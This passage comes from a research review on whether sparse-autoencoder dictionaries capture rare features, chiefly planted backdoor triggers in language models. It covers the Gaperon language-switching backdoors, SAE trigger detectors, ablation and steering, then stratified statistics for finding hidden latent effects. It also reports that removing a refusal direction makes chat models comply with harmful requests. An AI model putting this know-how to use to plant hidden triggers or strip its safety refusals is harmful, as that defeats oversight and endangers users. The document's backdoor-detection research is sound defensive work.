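The SAEs' training text was very similar to the text on which Anthropic had trained Sonnet, so a word that was rare in one was rare in the other. The team points out that this makes it unclear which frequency matters. Sonnet may never have formed separate features for the rarest elements, in which case the dictionary didn't miss them. Determining which frequency matters requires changing the SAE's training data while keeping the model fixed.

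The team also cautions that a concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. A latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. Some of the "missing" boroughs may be represented by several latents in this way. The completeness study can't show how many, because it was limited to single latents that matched a concept.

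### A second run finds different latents

Anthropic trained one dictionary of each size, so we don't know whether another run would have found the same 60% of boroughs. Work on other models suggests that many of the latents from another run would have been different from those in the first.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired up the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too (1 means parallel, 0 means at right angles). In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. In a smaller SAE for Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. When they trained nine of these smaller SAEs,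 about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

At least one of the unshared latents is interpretable. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its behaviour well. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might have concluded that dictionaries don't learn this concept.

Latents that fire often are more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and compared matched latents from independent runs:

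| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 belongs in the second row. The similarities in that row vary a lot, so many of these latents do recur. Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose, and stress that the average similarity over the whole dictionary can reach 0.80. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues report an average, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents above a cut-off, in a Llama dictionary eight times as large. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents, as we would expect if the common features are stable and the additional latents mostly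 describe rare ones.

Factors other than frequency also cause instability. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unshared latents that fire more often than latents shared by all nine runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the latents with the most effect on a model's predictions can be the least reproducible. They ranked GPT-2 latents by how much switching each one off worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

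They attribute this to a few enormous activation values, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Each run builds that direction from a different set of latents. When they removed it before training, 73–99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. But the share that recurred across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so this artefact accounts for only a small part of the general instability.

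An unmatched latent may also reflect a different way of dividing up the same information. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable, and about 8% still were when the SAEs were trained on 10 billion tokens. As a group, though, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run.

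Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data by confining 20 features to a plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. Their unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about one in 550, so the result may not carry over to features as rare as a trigger.

For all these reasons, a missing latent in one run is weak evidence. If a feature gets its own latent in half of all runs, five runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The type of SAE also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents in SAEs with the original ReLU design, though these reconstructed the activations less well. Extra seeds don't help if the trigger never occurs in the training data, because every run then has the same gap.

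### Whether rare features are in the error

Features missing from a dictionary end up in its reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to study this error in detail. They reasoned that whenever a missing feature is present in the activation, its direction appears in both the activation and the error, so a linear function of the activation should be able to predict that part of the error.

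They fitted such functions for hundreds of public SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. About half of the error was linearly predictable, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did. This is consistent with the predictable part containing features that larger dictionaries learn.

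As a further test, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other SAE, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

We can learn little about very rare features from the linear fits, however, because the fits use only about 247,000 tokens. A feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 would appear two or three times in that sample, and one at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary almost certainly wouldn't appear. Most of the error in the sample must therefore come from more common things. The team also found that large SAEs mostly do poorly on the same tokens as small ones, so some kinds of text seem to be hard for SAEs of any size.

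O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, applied the same analysis to medicine. They trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance and left less error that was linearly predictable. This suggests that the general-purpose SAEs had left medical features in the error because they lacked room for them. Some of the gain may instead come from the uniform format of the questions, which a specialised SAE can learn easily.

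*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes to recover such features by training a second SAE on the first one's error, using text from the domain of interest. Both approaches require knowing the domain in advance. Medicine is also far more common in ordinary text than a backdoor trigger.

Overall reconstruction error is a poor indicator of which features a dictionary is missing. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, all four SAE designs Korznikov and colleagues compared explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered far more of the features than the other three. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan identified can distort the figure even more. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A feature could be missing entirely from such a dictionary with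 almost no effect on the total variance explained.

### From rare words to rare conditions

The frequency rule comes from concepts that a single word can name. To apply it to a condition-gated feature, we would have to count how often the whole condition holds. The rule also does not include a feature's strength, which can make up for rarity if the gain formula is right.

Backdoors also separate a concept's frequency in the model's training data from its frequency in the SAE's, which coincide in the Claude study. Whoever inserts a backdoor trains the model on many triggered examples, which should lead it to form a feature for them, while an ordinary pool of web text may contain none. The study's four categories of words include nothing that is common in the model's training data and absent from the SAE's, so its curve doesn't show what a dictionary does in that case.

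## Experiments: changing the data the dictionary is trained on

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained SAEs on language models with a known backdoor, using three versions of the same text that differed in how often the backdoor's trigger occurred. This separates the trigger's frequency in the SAE's training data from its frequency in the model's training data. It is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of whether pooled dictionaries miss a trigger.

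### A harmless backdoor with a known path

The models belong to Gaperon, an openly released English-French family whose developers planted two triggers during pretraining (*Gaperon*, 2025). Each trigger is three Latin words. English text continues in French after one trigger and in German after the other. The developers scattered 25,600 examples of each trigger through a corpus of trillions of tokens, and each example appeared once in training. On 1,000 new English documents, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3% of the time after the corresponding trigger.

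Two earlier studies traced how the switch works. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran the models on fake Latin triggers, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on real triggers, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They did the same for ordinary text in each language. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary language choice, compared with almost none expected by chance. This suggests that the backdoor largely reuses heads the model already used to choose a language.

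In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into the activation at its last token. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) turns it into French output. Replacing that one activation, at any layer, with one from a run without the trigger almost eliminated the preference for French.

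Linear probes trained to tell French from English text classified triggered activations as English through most of the middle and late layers. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The causal result is therefore firmer than the geometric one. Whatever the exact geometry, the middle layers contain a signal that later layers need for the switch and that a search for French would not find. This makes the signal a good example of a condition-gated feature.

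### Three mixes for the same model

Antoun and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens. About 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger in the ordinary mix, which was taken from Gaperon's pretraining data, compared with about 1% in the enriched mix and none in the trigger-free mix.

For the 8B model, they compared two SAE designs at layers 15 and 26. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and set any value below it to zero. Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so the first quarter of the latents must give a decent reconstruction on its own. They trained both designs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total of all layers' outputs so far. They used two dictionary sizes (32,768 and 131,072 latents) and two sparsity settings at each site, for a total of 12 SAEs per design, layer and mix.

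They then measured how well each latent distinguishes the last token of a trigger from control text. There were 5,000 triggered prompts. The controls were 10,000 requests to translate something into the target language, and 100,000 documents (about 100 million tokens) from the pretraining mix with the triggers removed. The translation requests are there to exclude latents that merely represent French or translation. The score is

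$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that fall on triggers, and the recall $R$ is the share of triggers on which it fires.

Control tokens outnumber triggers by about 20,000 to one, so even rare false positives lower F1 sharply. A latent that fires on every trigger has an F1 of about 0.95 if it also fires on one control token in 175,000, but only 0.30 if it fires on one in 4,200, even though it is still very selective.

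The table shows the scores with the ordinary and enriched mixes. Each SAE's score is that of its best latent, and "best" and "median" refer to the best and median scores among the 12 SAEs.

| Target | Layer | Mix | JumpReLU best | JumpReLU median | Matryoshka best | Matryoshka median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.324 | 0.810 | 0.348 |
| French | 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
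| French | 26 | Ordinary | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| French | 26 | Enriched | 0.868 | 0.129 | 0.959 | 0.057 |
| German | 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.700 | 0.957 | 0.619 |
| German | 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| German | 26 | Ordinary | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.088 |
| German | 26 | Enriched | 0.743 | 0.106 | 0.957 | 0.084 |

At layer 15, the best ordinary SAEs had a good detector for either trigger, which counts against the strong form of the worry. But the typical ordinary SAE had no good detector for French, while the typical enriched SAE had a perfect one. The model, layer and SAE settings were the same, so the extra triggered text is the obvious cause, and the result is the clearest evidence so far for the weak form.

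The results at layer 26 are less clear. The best French detector improved from 0.296 to 0.868 with JumpReLU and from 0.131 to 0.959 with Matryoshka, but the medians didn't improve. A few SAEs gained a detector from the enriched data but most did not, so fifty times as many triggers were not enough to make a detector likely at this layer.

The researchers also obtained the best scores by picking the highest-scoring latent out of tens of thousands and then the highest-scoring of 12 SAEs, and they needed the trigger to make these choices.

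### Rarer than the frequency rule allows

Anthropic found that a concept has a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency is about one over the number of live latents. By that measure, the good detectors in ordinary SAEs are surprising. Suppose each triggered example fills one of the 1,024-token passages on which the SAEs were trained. The end of a trigger then occurs on about one token in 5 million in the ordinary mix and one in 100,000 in the enriched mix. For a dictionary with 131,072 latents, all of them live, the 50% point would be a frequency of one in 131,072. The ordinary triggers are about 40 times rarer than that, and the enriched triggers are only slightly more common than that.

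One possible reason is that the signal is strong enough to make up for its rarity. Another is that the detectors are not latents for the trigger itself. The controls contain ordinary documents and translation requests but no near misses, such as other Latin phrases or the same tokens in a different order, so a latent for the end of a Latin phrase could score very well. The circuit studies did use near misses as controls, and the scrambled tokens hardly affected the model's output language.

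The trigger-free SAEs make this second explanation more plausible. Their training data did not contain the trigger, yet at layer 15 their best detectors reached 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, not far below the ordinary SAEs. These detectors must have formed because of something else in the text.

Some latents detect both triggers. In one of the enriched SAEs, the same latent was the best detector for both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. A latent that fires on both can still score this high because the controls for one trigger didn't include the other. This latent may represent a real feature of the model, something like "a planted phrase has just ended", or it may merge two features. In the 8B model, enriched SAEs had at least one good detector shared by the two triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare, while in the 1B model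 they had none.

### Why a good detector may not control the switch

Antoun and colleagues tested whether the ten best detectors in each SAE affect the model's output. To ablate these latents, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with the latents set to zero, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still continued in the target language. To steer the model, they added one latent's direction to the activation on 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how many continuations switched to the target language.

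In the enriched JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15, the attention output, MLP output and residual stream all had perfect French detectors. Ablating them reduced the share of French continuations by at most 2 percentage points in the attention and MLP outputs, but by up to 79 points in the residual stream. For German, the largest reductions were 1, 4 and 92 points, respectively.

The difference comes from the circuit, in which the trigger signal enters the residual stream in layers 3 to 7, before layer 15. A latent in layer 15's attention output may fire because the heads have read the signal, but setting that latent to zero only removes what it adds at layer 15. The signal still continues to the last layer.

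Latents can also fire too late in the model to affect the output language. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French detector fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and its direction mostly promoted common French words. By that layer, the model has already switched to French. Ablating this latent and the other two candidates did not lower the French rate, which was 71% before ablation and 77% after.

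An enriched SAE with 32,768 latents gave the clearest French result in the residual stream at layer 15. Its reconstruction preserved the switch to French on 82% of triggered prompts, and ablation cut this to 3%. After ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so it mostly restored normal behaviour instead of breaking the model. Steering with one of the SAE's latents produced French on 89% of the prompts without a trigger.

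For German, the same SAE could suppress the switch completely but never induce it. But a latent from one of Antoun and colleagues' trigger-free SAEs steered 93% of prompts into German, so one direction can be enough to produce it. This is evidence against their suggestion that one direction isn't enough because the model saw so little German in training (less than 1% of the data). The choice of latents may better explain the failure, since they steered only with the ten best trigger detectors. In an enriched SAE, these may all respond to the trigger itself. A trigger-free SAE has no such latents, so its top ten could include some that represent the German language.

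Enrichment also seems to have made suppression easier. The largest valid reduction at layer 15 rose from 38 to 79 points for French and from 2 to 92 for German. In the two SAEs with the largest French reductions, the best single latent accounted for 23 of the 38 points without enrichment and 67 of the 79 with it. Ordinary SAEs may spread the feature over several latents while enriched ones concentrate it in one, but a comparison of one SAE of each kind is only weak evidence for this.

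Another problem with the German comparison is that Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation only if the SAE's reconstruction still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts. If the ordinary SAEs for the residual stream failed this check, the 2 points would come from the attention or MLP outputs, where ablation hardly ever works. The low figure would then not measure how well the latents control the switch.

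### When the reconstruction loses the backdoor

Two of the excluded SAEs, both trigger-free and for the residual stream at layer 15, had latents that steered the model into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, without ablating anything, triggered prompts switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The intact model switches languages on more than 98% of triggered prompts.

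This is causal evidence of an absent feature. The only change is that the later layers get $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, so something they needed for the switch was probably in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The SAE could have a latent for French and still lose the switch, because the trigger signal in the middle layers differs from ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues likewise interpret their result to mean that the trigger-free SAEs had learned latents for switching language but not the route from the trigger to the switch.

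This is a useful test for missing features because it doesn't require finding or interpreting a latent. It also measures what a feature does rather than how much variance it explains, which is almost zero for a rare feature.

The test is not yet specific enough, though. At layer 15 there were four enriched JumpReLU SAEs for the residual stream:

| Latents | Target number active per token | Best French F1 | French after reconstruction | Best German F1 | German after reconstruction |
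|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 82% | 0.999 | 92% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 89% | 1.000 | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 11% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 33% |

The two SAEs with the looser sparsity target had perfect detectors and plenty of triggers in their training data, but their reconstructions still lost most or all of the switching. Perhaps their detectors fire at the right time but have directions that leave out information that the later layers use, or perhaps these SAEs reconstruct badly in some way that disrupts the model. The same could be true of the trigger-free SAEs, so we can't be confident that the missing triggers caused their losses.

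SAEs trained without triggers don't always lose the switch either. At layer 26, the best French detector in this group had an F1 of 0.17, but reconstructions preserved the switch on 75% of triggered prompts for French and 92% for German. Ablation then reduced both rates to 39%. For French, this reduction was larger than for any SAE trained with triggers at that layer. The signal at layer 26 may have begun to resemble ordinary French, which was in every SAE's training data, but the probes found little sign of French there.

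A stricter version of the test would need controls. One is to use the same reconstruction on ordinary requests for a French translation. If those still produce French and the trigger doesn't, the SAE has lost something specific to the trigger and not the ability to write French. Another is to restore part of the error. Adding all of it back just gives the original activation, so the behaviour is bound to return. It would be more informative to add only the average difference

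$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[x-\hat{x} \mid \text{trigger}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[x-\hat{x} \mid \text{scrambled trigger}\big]$$

at the trigger's last token. If the model switches language with $\hat{x}+\delta$ but not with $\hat{x}$, the missing feature is in the error, and $\delta$ gives its approximate direction.

The result also depends on where the SAE is applied. At the attention and MLP outputs of layer 15, every enriched JumpReLU SAE preserved at least 91% of the switching, because the signal bypasses those sites in the residual stream. The French trigger is also unusually easy to test because its signal stays at one position. If a backdoor had several parallel routes, it could still work after an SAE lost the feature on one of them, and the test would not detect the missing feature. The test also requires a known trigger, so it would mainly be useful for comparing SAE training methods,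 using backdoors that researchers have planted themselves.

### Refusal and the wrong kind of text

The idea that training text determines what an SAE contains is older than the Gaperon work. In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used web text and the other used real conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, all in the model's chat format.

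They looked for the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. This direction is a useful target because earlier work had shown that removing it from the activations stops a chat model from refusing. A single latent from the chat-trained SAE approximated it better than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE did. Removing the best chat-trained latent's direction made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more reliably than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the web-trained SAE fired on words like "bomb", and removing its direction was much less effective.

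Ordinary quality measures showed little sign of this. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-trained one 75%. The two SAEs differed by only 6 points on average, but they differed greatly on the feature the researchers cared about.

They also trained SAEs on the base version of the model, before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. This result needs some caution because the experiment used one small model and one SAE per condition, and dictionaries vary considerably between runs.

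*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, seems to point the other way. The researchers trained SAEs on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each, and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models with chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The researchers conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. If so, an SAE could contain the features that make up a new behaviour without having been trained on examples of it.

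They tested this with refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time. The latents came from an SAE trained only on a base model's activations on web text, so this is evidence against the strong form of the claim.

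However, the combination matched the refusal direction poorly. With 64 latents, the cosine similarity was 0.51, and 74% of the direction's squared length was missing. With one latent, the similarity was 0.10. This looks like the scattering described earlier. The 2024 experiment found much the same for its web-trained SAE, so the two studies differ more in how they value a usable combination than in their evidence.

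The variance figures are weak evidence that a dictionary captures backdoors, because averages over all chat text hide rare features. Refusal is also an easy case for reuse, since a model trained on the web already has features for harm, crime and apology, but not for an arbitrary trigger. Gaperon's backdoor seems to fall in between. The switch reuses existing language heads, but probes for French did not detect the signal in the middle layers. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

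### Dictionaries for one subject, and what they cost

One remedy for an SAE that misses features rare in its training data is to train it on data where they are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, did this without collecting a large specialised dataset. They started with a general SAE for the model Gemma 2B and about 9,200 tokens of physics papers. They used the papers as a query to retrieve 13.9 million similar tokens from a general web collection, then continued training the SAE on those. Retrieving text by meaning rather than by keywords helped the SAE generalise better to a different style of physics text. The specialised SAE preserved more of the model's ability to predict physics text than one trained further on the whole collection, and its latents covered more of the rare physics words.

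They also tested whether such an SAE helps correct a biased classifier. The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it mostly relied on gender. The researchers switched off the latents that carried gender information. With general SAEs, accuracy for the group it classified worst (female professors, for example) rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. With SAEs specialised on text similar to five biographies, it rose to 88.5%. But after the classifier was retrained, the two approaches were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

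Their other proposal changes the loss instead of the data. It replaces the average loss with a tilted one,

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of a batch of $N$ tokens. When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is the largest loss in the batch. Take a batch of 4,096 tokens with a loss of 1 on each, except for one triggered token with a loss of 25. The average is 1.006, so the triggered token barely matters. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 16.7, nearly all of it due to that token.

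In a toy SAE with 64 latents, tilting reduced the error on rare words and slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, it gave a latent to more of the rare words. Tilting can't help with a condition that never occurs in the training data, and it gives more weight to every token that is hard to reconstruct, including those of no interest. Muhamed and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which tilted SAEs cover more concepts but give less precise control over each one.

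O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope. The training data consisted of about 195,000 medical questions and answers, some 183,000 of which came from a single set of entrance-exam questions. The resulting dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison include ones for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get". These examples are hand-picked, but they fit the idea that a general dictionary's latents represent what is common across all kinds of text.

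Narrow training has drawbacks, some of which a general dictionary avoids. In the 2024 refusal experiment, the chat-trained SAE did better on chat but explained 74% of the variance on web text, compared with 81% for the web-trained one. SAEs can also learn the format of their data instead of its subject. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on the original physics sample, results improved on similar papers but got worse on physics questions written as instructions. Training on the uniformly formatted medical questions carries the same risk, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't test their SAEs on other kinds of medical text.

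Adding latents for a subject can also split its features more finely. A general dictionary might have one latent for fractures where a medical one has separate latents for the femur, the wrist and the skull. No single latent in the medical dictionary would cover fractures as a whole, and an analyst would have more latents to check. In the physics experiment, specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary loss were no easier to interpret than the baseline, though they reconstructed better. Muhamed and colleagues point to earlier work in which finer latents were harder to interpret. The tilted SAEs, which had broader latents, scored higher on interpretability.

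Specialised datasets also tend to be small. The medical SAEs had about one-eightieth as much training data as each Gaperon SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can reconstruct activations well with far less data than usual, but that they need more data to learn the same latents reliably across runs. A medical SAE could therefore score very well on variance explained even if many of its latents would be different in a second run. Starting from a general SAE and adding specialised text, as Muhamed and colleagues did, may reduce this problem, as may using a mix like Gaperon's enriched one, which is 99% ordinary data. But preparing either kind of data requires already having an example of what the SAE is supposed to find.

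## Stratified analysis: effects that an average over mixed data conceals

To find an overlooked latent, an analyst has to compare the right groups of prompts. Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for over a century, because a drug can help most patients but do nothing for a small group, or even harm them. Their methods also apply to SAEs, with the latent in place of the drug and a behaviour such as refusal in place of the disease.

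### Three ways to get the same average

Suppose 20% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 5% of everyone else. The risk ratio is 4.0. Epidemiologists call this a crude estimate because it treats everyone as one group. *Stratified Analysis*, a primer from San José State University, describes three populations that share these totals but look very different once we divide them into strata, which are subsets of the data in which a third factor is constant.

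| Ratio in stratum 1 | Ratio in stratum 2 | Crude ratio | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Same effect everywhere |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Confounding |
| 1.0 | 23.5 | 4.0 | Effect modification |

In the confounded population, the chemical has no effect on illness. About 24% of people in the high-risk stratum and about 3% in the low-risk stratum fall ill, whether or not they were exposed. But 800 of the 900 people in the high-risk stratum were exposed, compared with 200 of the 1,100 in the low-risk stratum, so the chemical looks dangerous when the strata are pooled. The factor that defines the strata is a confounder because it is associated with exposure and independently affects the outcome.

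Effect modification is a difference in the effect between strata. It is a finding to report, unlike confounding, which is a bias to remove. In the bottom row, the crude ratio of 4.0 is wrong for every stratum.

In Simpson's paradox, an association in the whole population changes, disappears or reverses within the strata. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces it to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903. The paper's example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where the six largest majors together accepted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, but four of the six accepted women at a higher rate than men. Many men but few women had applied to a major that accepted 64% of its applicants.

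Differences between groups of prompts can also dominate a pooled analysis of latents. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) fitted linear probes that use a latent's activation to predict how likely a model is to give a certain answer, across eleven tasks and four model-SAE pairs. When they pooled all the prompts for a task, most of the typical probe's coefficient came from differences between groups of prompts with different answers or lengths. They therefore ran their analysis within strata where the task, the answer and the number of tokens were fixed.

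Arah (2008) stresses in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* that whether to trust the crude or the stratified estimate depends on what causes what, so statistics alone can't settle the choice. Stratifying by the prompt's language is safe, since a latent can't change the prompt. Stratifying by response length could remove part of the latent's effect, because the latent may influence the length.

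### A latent that matters on 1% of prompts

Suppose an analyst wants to know which latents are associated with refusal. One latent fires on 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary prompts and on 50 of 100 prompts that meet some condition.

| Prompts | Refusals when it fires | Refusals when it doesn't | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) | 1 |
| With the condition | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 |
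| Pooled | 240 of 1,050 (23%) | 1,810 of 9,050 (20%) | 1.14 |

Under the condition, refusal is four times as common when the latent fires. But the pooled ratio is only 1.14, so an analyst who sorts thousands of latents by that ratio would probably never look at this one.

The standard way to adjust for a third factor is the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, from 1959:

$$\mathrm{RR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k a_k\, n_{0k}/n_k}{\sum_k c_k\, n_{1k}/n_k}$$

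Stratum $k$ has $n_k$ prompts. The latent fires on $n_{1k}$ of them, with $a_k$ refusals, and stays silent on $n_{0k}$, with $c_k$ refusals. In the example, this gives

$$\frac{200 \times 9000/10000 + 40 \times 50/100}{1800 \times 1000/10000 + 10 \times 50/100} = \frac{180 + 20}{180 + 5} \approx 1.08.$$

After adjustment, the latent looks even less interesting. Noma and Nagashima (2016), in *A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators*, show that when the ratios differ between strata, the estimate converges to a weighted average of them. The weights here are the two terms in the denominator, 180 and 5, so the stratum with the condition gets less than 3% of the weight. An analyst can therefore adjust correctly for the right condition and still conclude that it hardly matters.

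A common shortcut, mentioned in the primer, is to treat a gap between the crude and adjusted estimates as a sign of confounding. That would mislead us here. When the latent is inactive, the refusal rate is 20% in both strata, so the condition doesn't cause refusals by itself. The gap between 1.14 and 1.08 arises only because the two estimates weight the strata differently. According to the primer, one should check for effect modification before confounding and, if there is any, report each stratum separately.

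In real data, pooling can hide both an effect and how it differs between groups. Noma and Nagashima reanalyse a study of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, in which the crude risk ratio for recurrence was 1.01, suggesting almost no effect. But the ratio was 0.91 among women whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes and 0.67 among the others. The women whose cancer had spread were at higher risk and took the drug more often, which hid the benefit. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio was 0.83, which showed the benefit but not the difference between the two groups.

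The pooled ratio also depends on the mix of prompts. If the condition held on half the prompts instead of 1%, and the rates in each stratum stayed the same, the ratio would be 3.5. Two analysts with the same model and dictionary could therefore disagree about a latent just because they collected different mixes of prompts.

The latent in this example also fires on ordinary prompts. If a latent fires only under the condition, the comparison of averages described earlier is enough. Stratified ratios matter most for latents that fire in both strata but predict different things in each.

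### Testing whether the strata differ

A test of homogeneity measures how badly the data fit the assumption that all strata share one effect. According to *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran’s Q-statistic*, the Breslow-Day test is often the best of the older ones. It uses odds ratios instead of risk ratios. A refusal rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the odds ratios in the example are 1 and 16. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, $\hat\psi$, is 1.10. The test statistic is

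$$X^2_{BD} = \sum_k \frac{\big(x_k - X_k(\hat\psi)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x_k \mid \hat\psi)},$$

where $x_k$ is the number of refusals in stratum $k$ when the latent fires, and $X_k(\hat\psi)$ is the number we would expect if the common odds ratio were correct. Under the condition, we would expect 25.6 refusals but observe 40. The statistic is about 34.5, a value that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. So the test easily detects what the adjusted estimate concealed.

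The test needs enough prompts under the rare condition. With 20 instead of 100, and the same rates, the statistic falls to about 7.1, and a value at least that large has a probability of about 0.0075 by chance. That would be fairly convincing for a single latent chosen in advance, but someone testing 32,768 latents would expect about 250 such results by chance. The imbalance also reduces power. *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials* (Bagheri, Ayatollahi and Jafari, 2011) reports simulations in which Breslow-Day and two other tests lost power when the same total sample was divided unequally.

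Whether an effect appears to differ across strata can also depend on the scale. *Estimation of a Common Effect Parameter from Follow-Up Data* warns that an effect can look the same across strata as a ratio but vary as a difference, or the reverse. In the tamoxifen study, the risk ratios of 0.91 and 0.67 are clearly different, but the drug was associated with almost the same drop in risk in both groups, 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

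Effects that point in opposite directions can cancel completely. In 1985, Gail and Simon called this a qualitative or crossover interaction and developed a test for it. If $D_i$ is the estimated effect in stratum $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its standard error, the test uses two sums:

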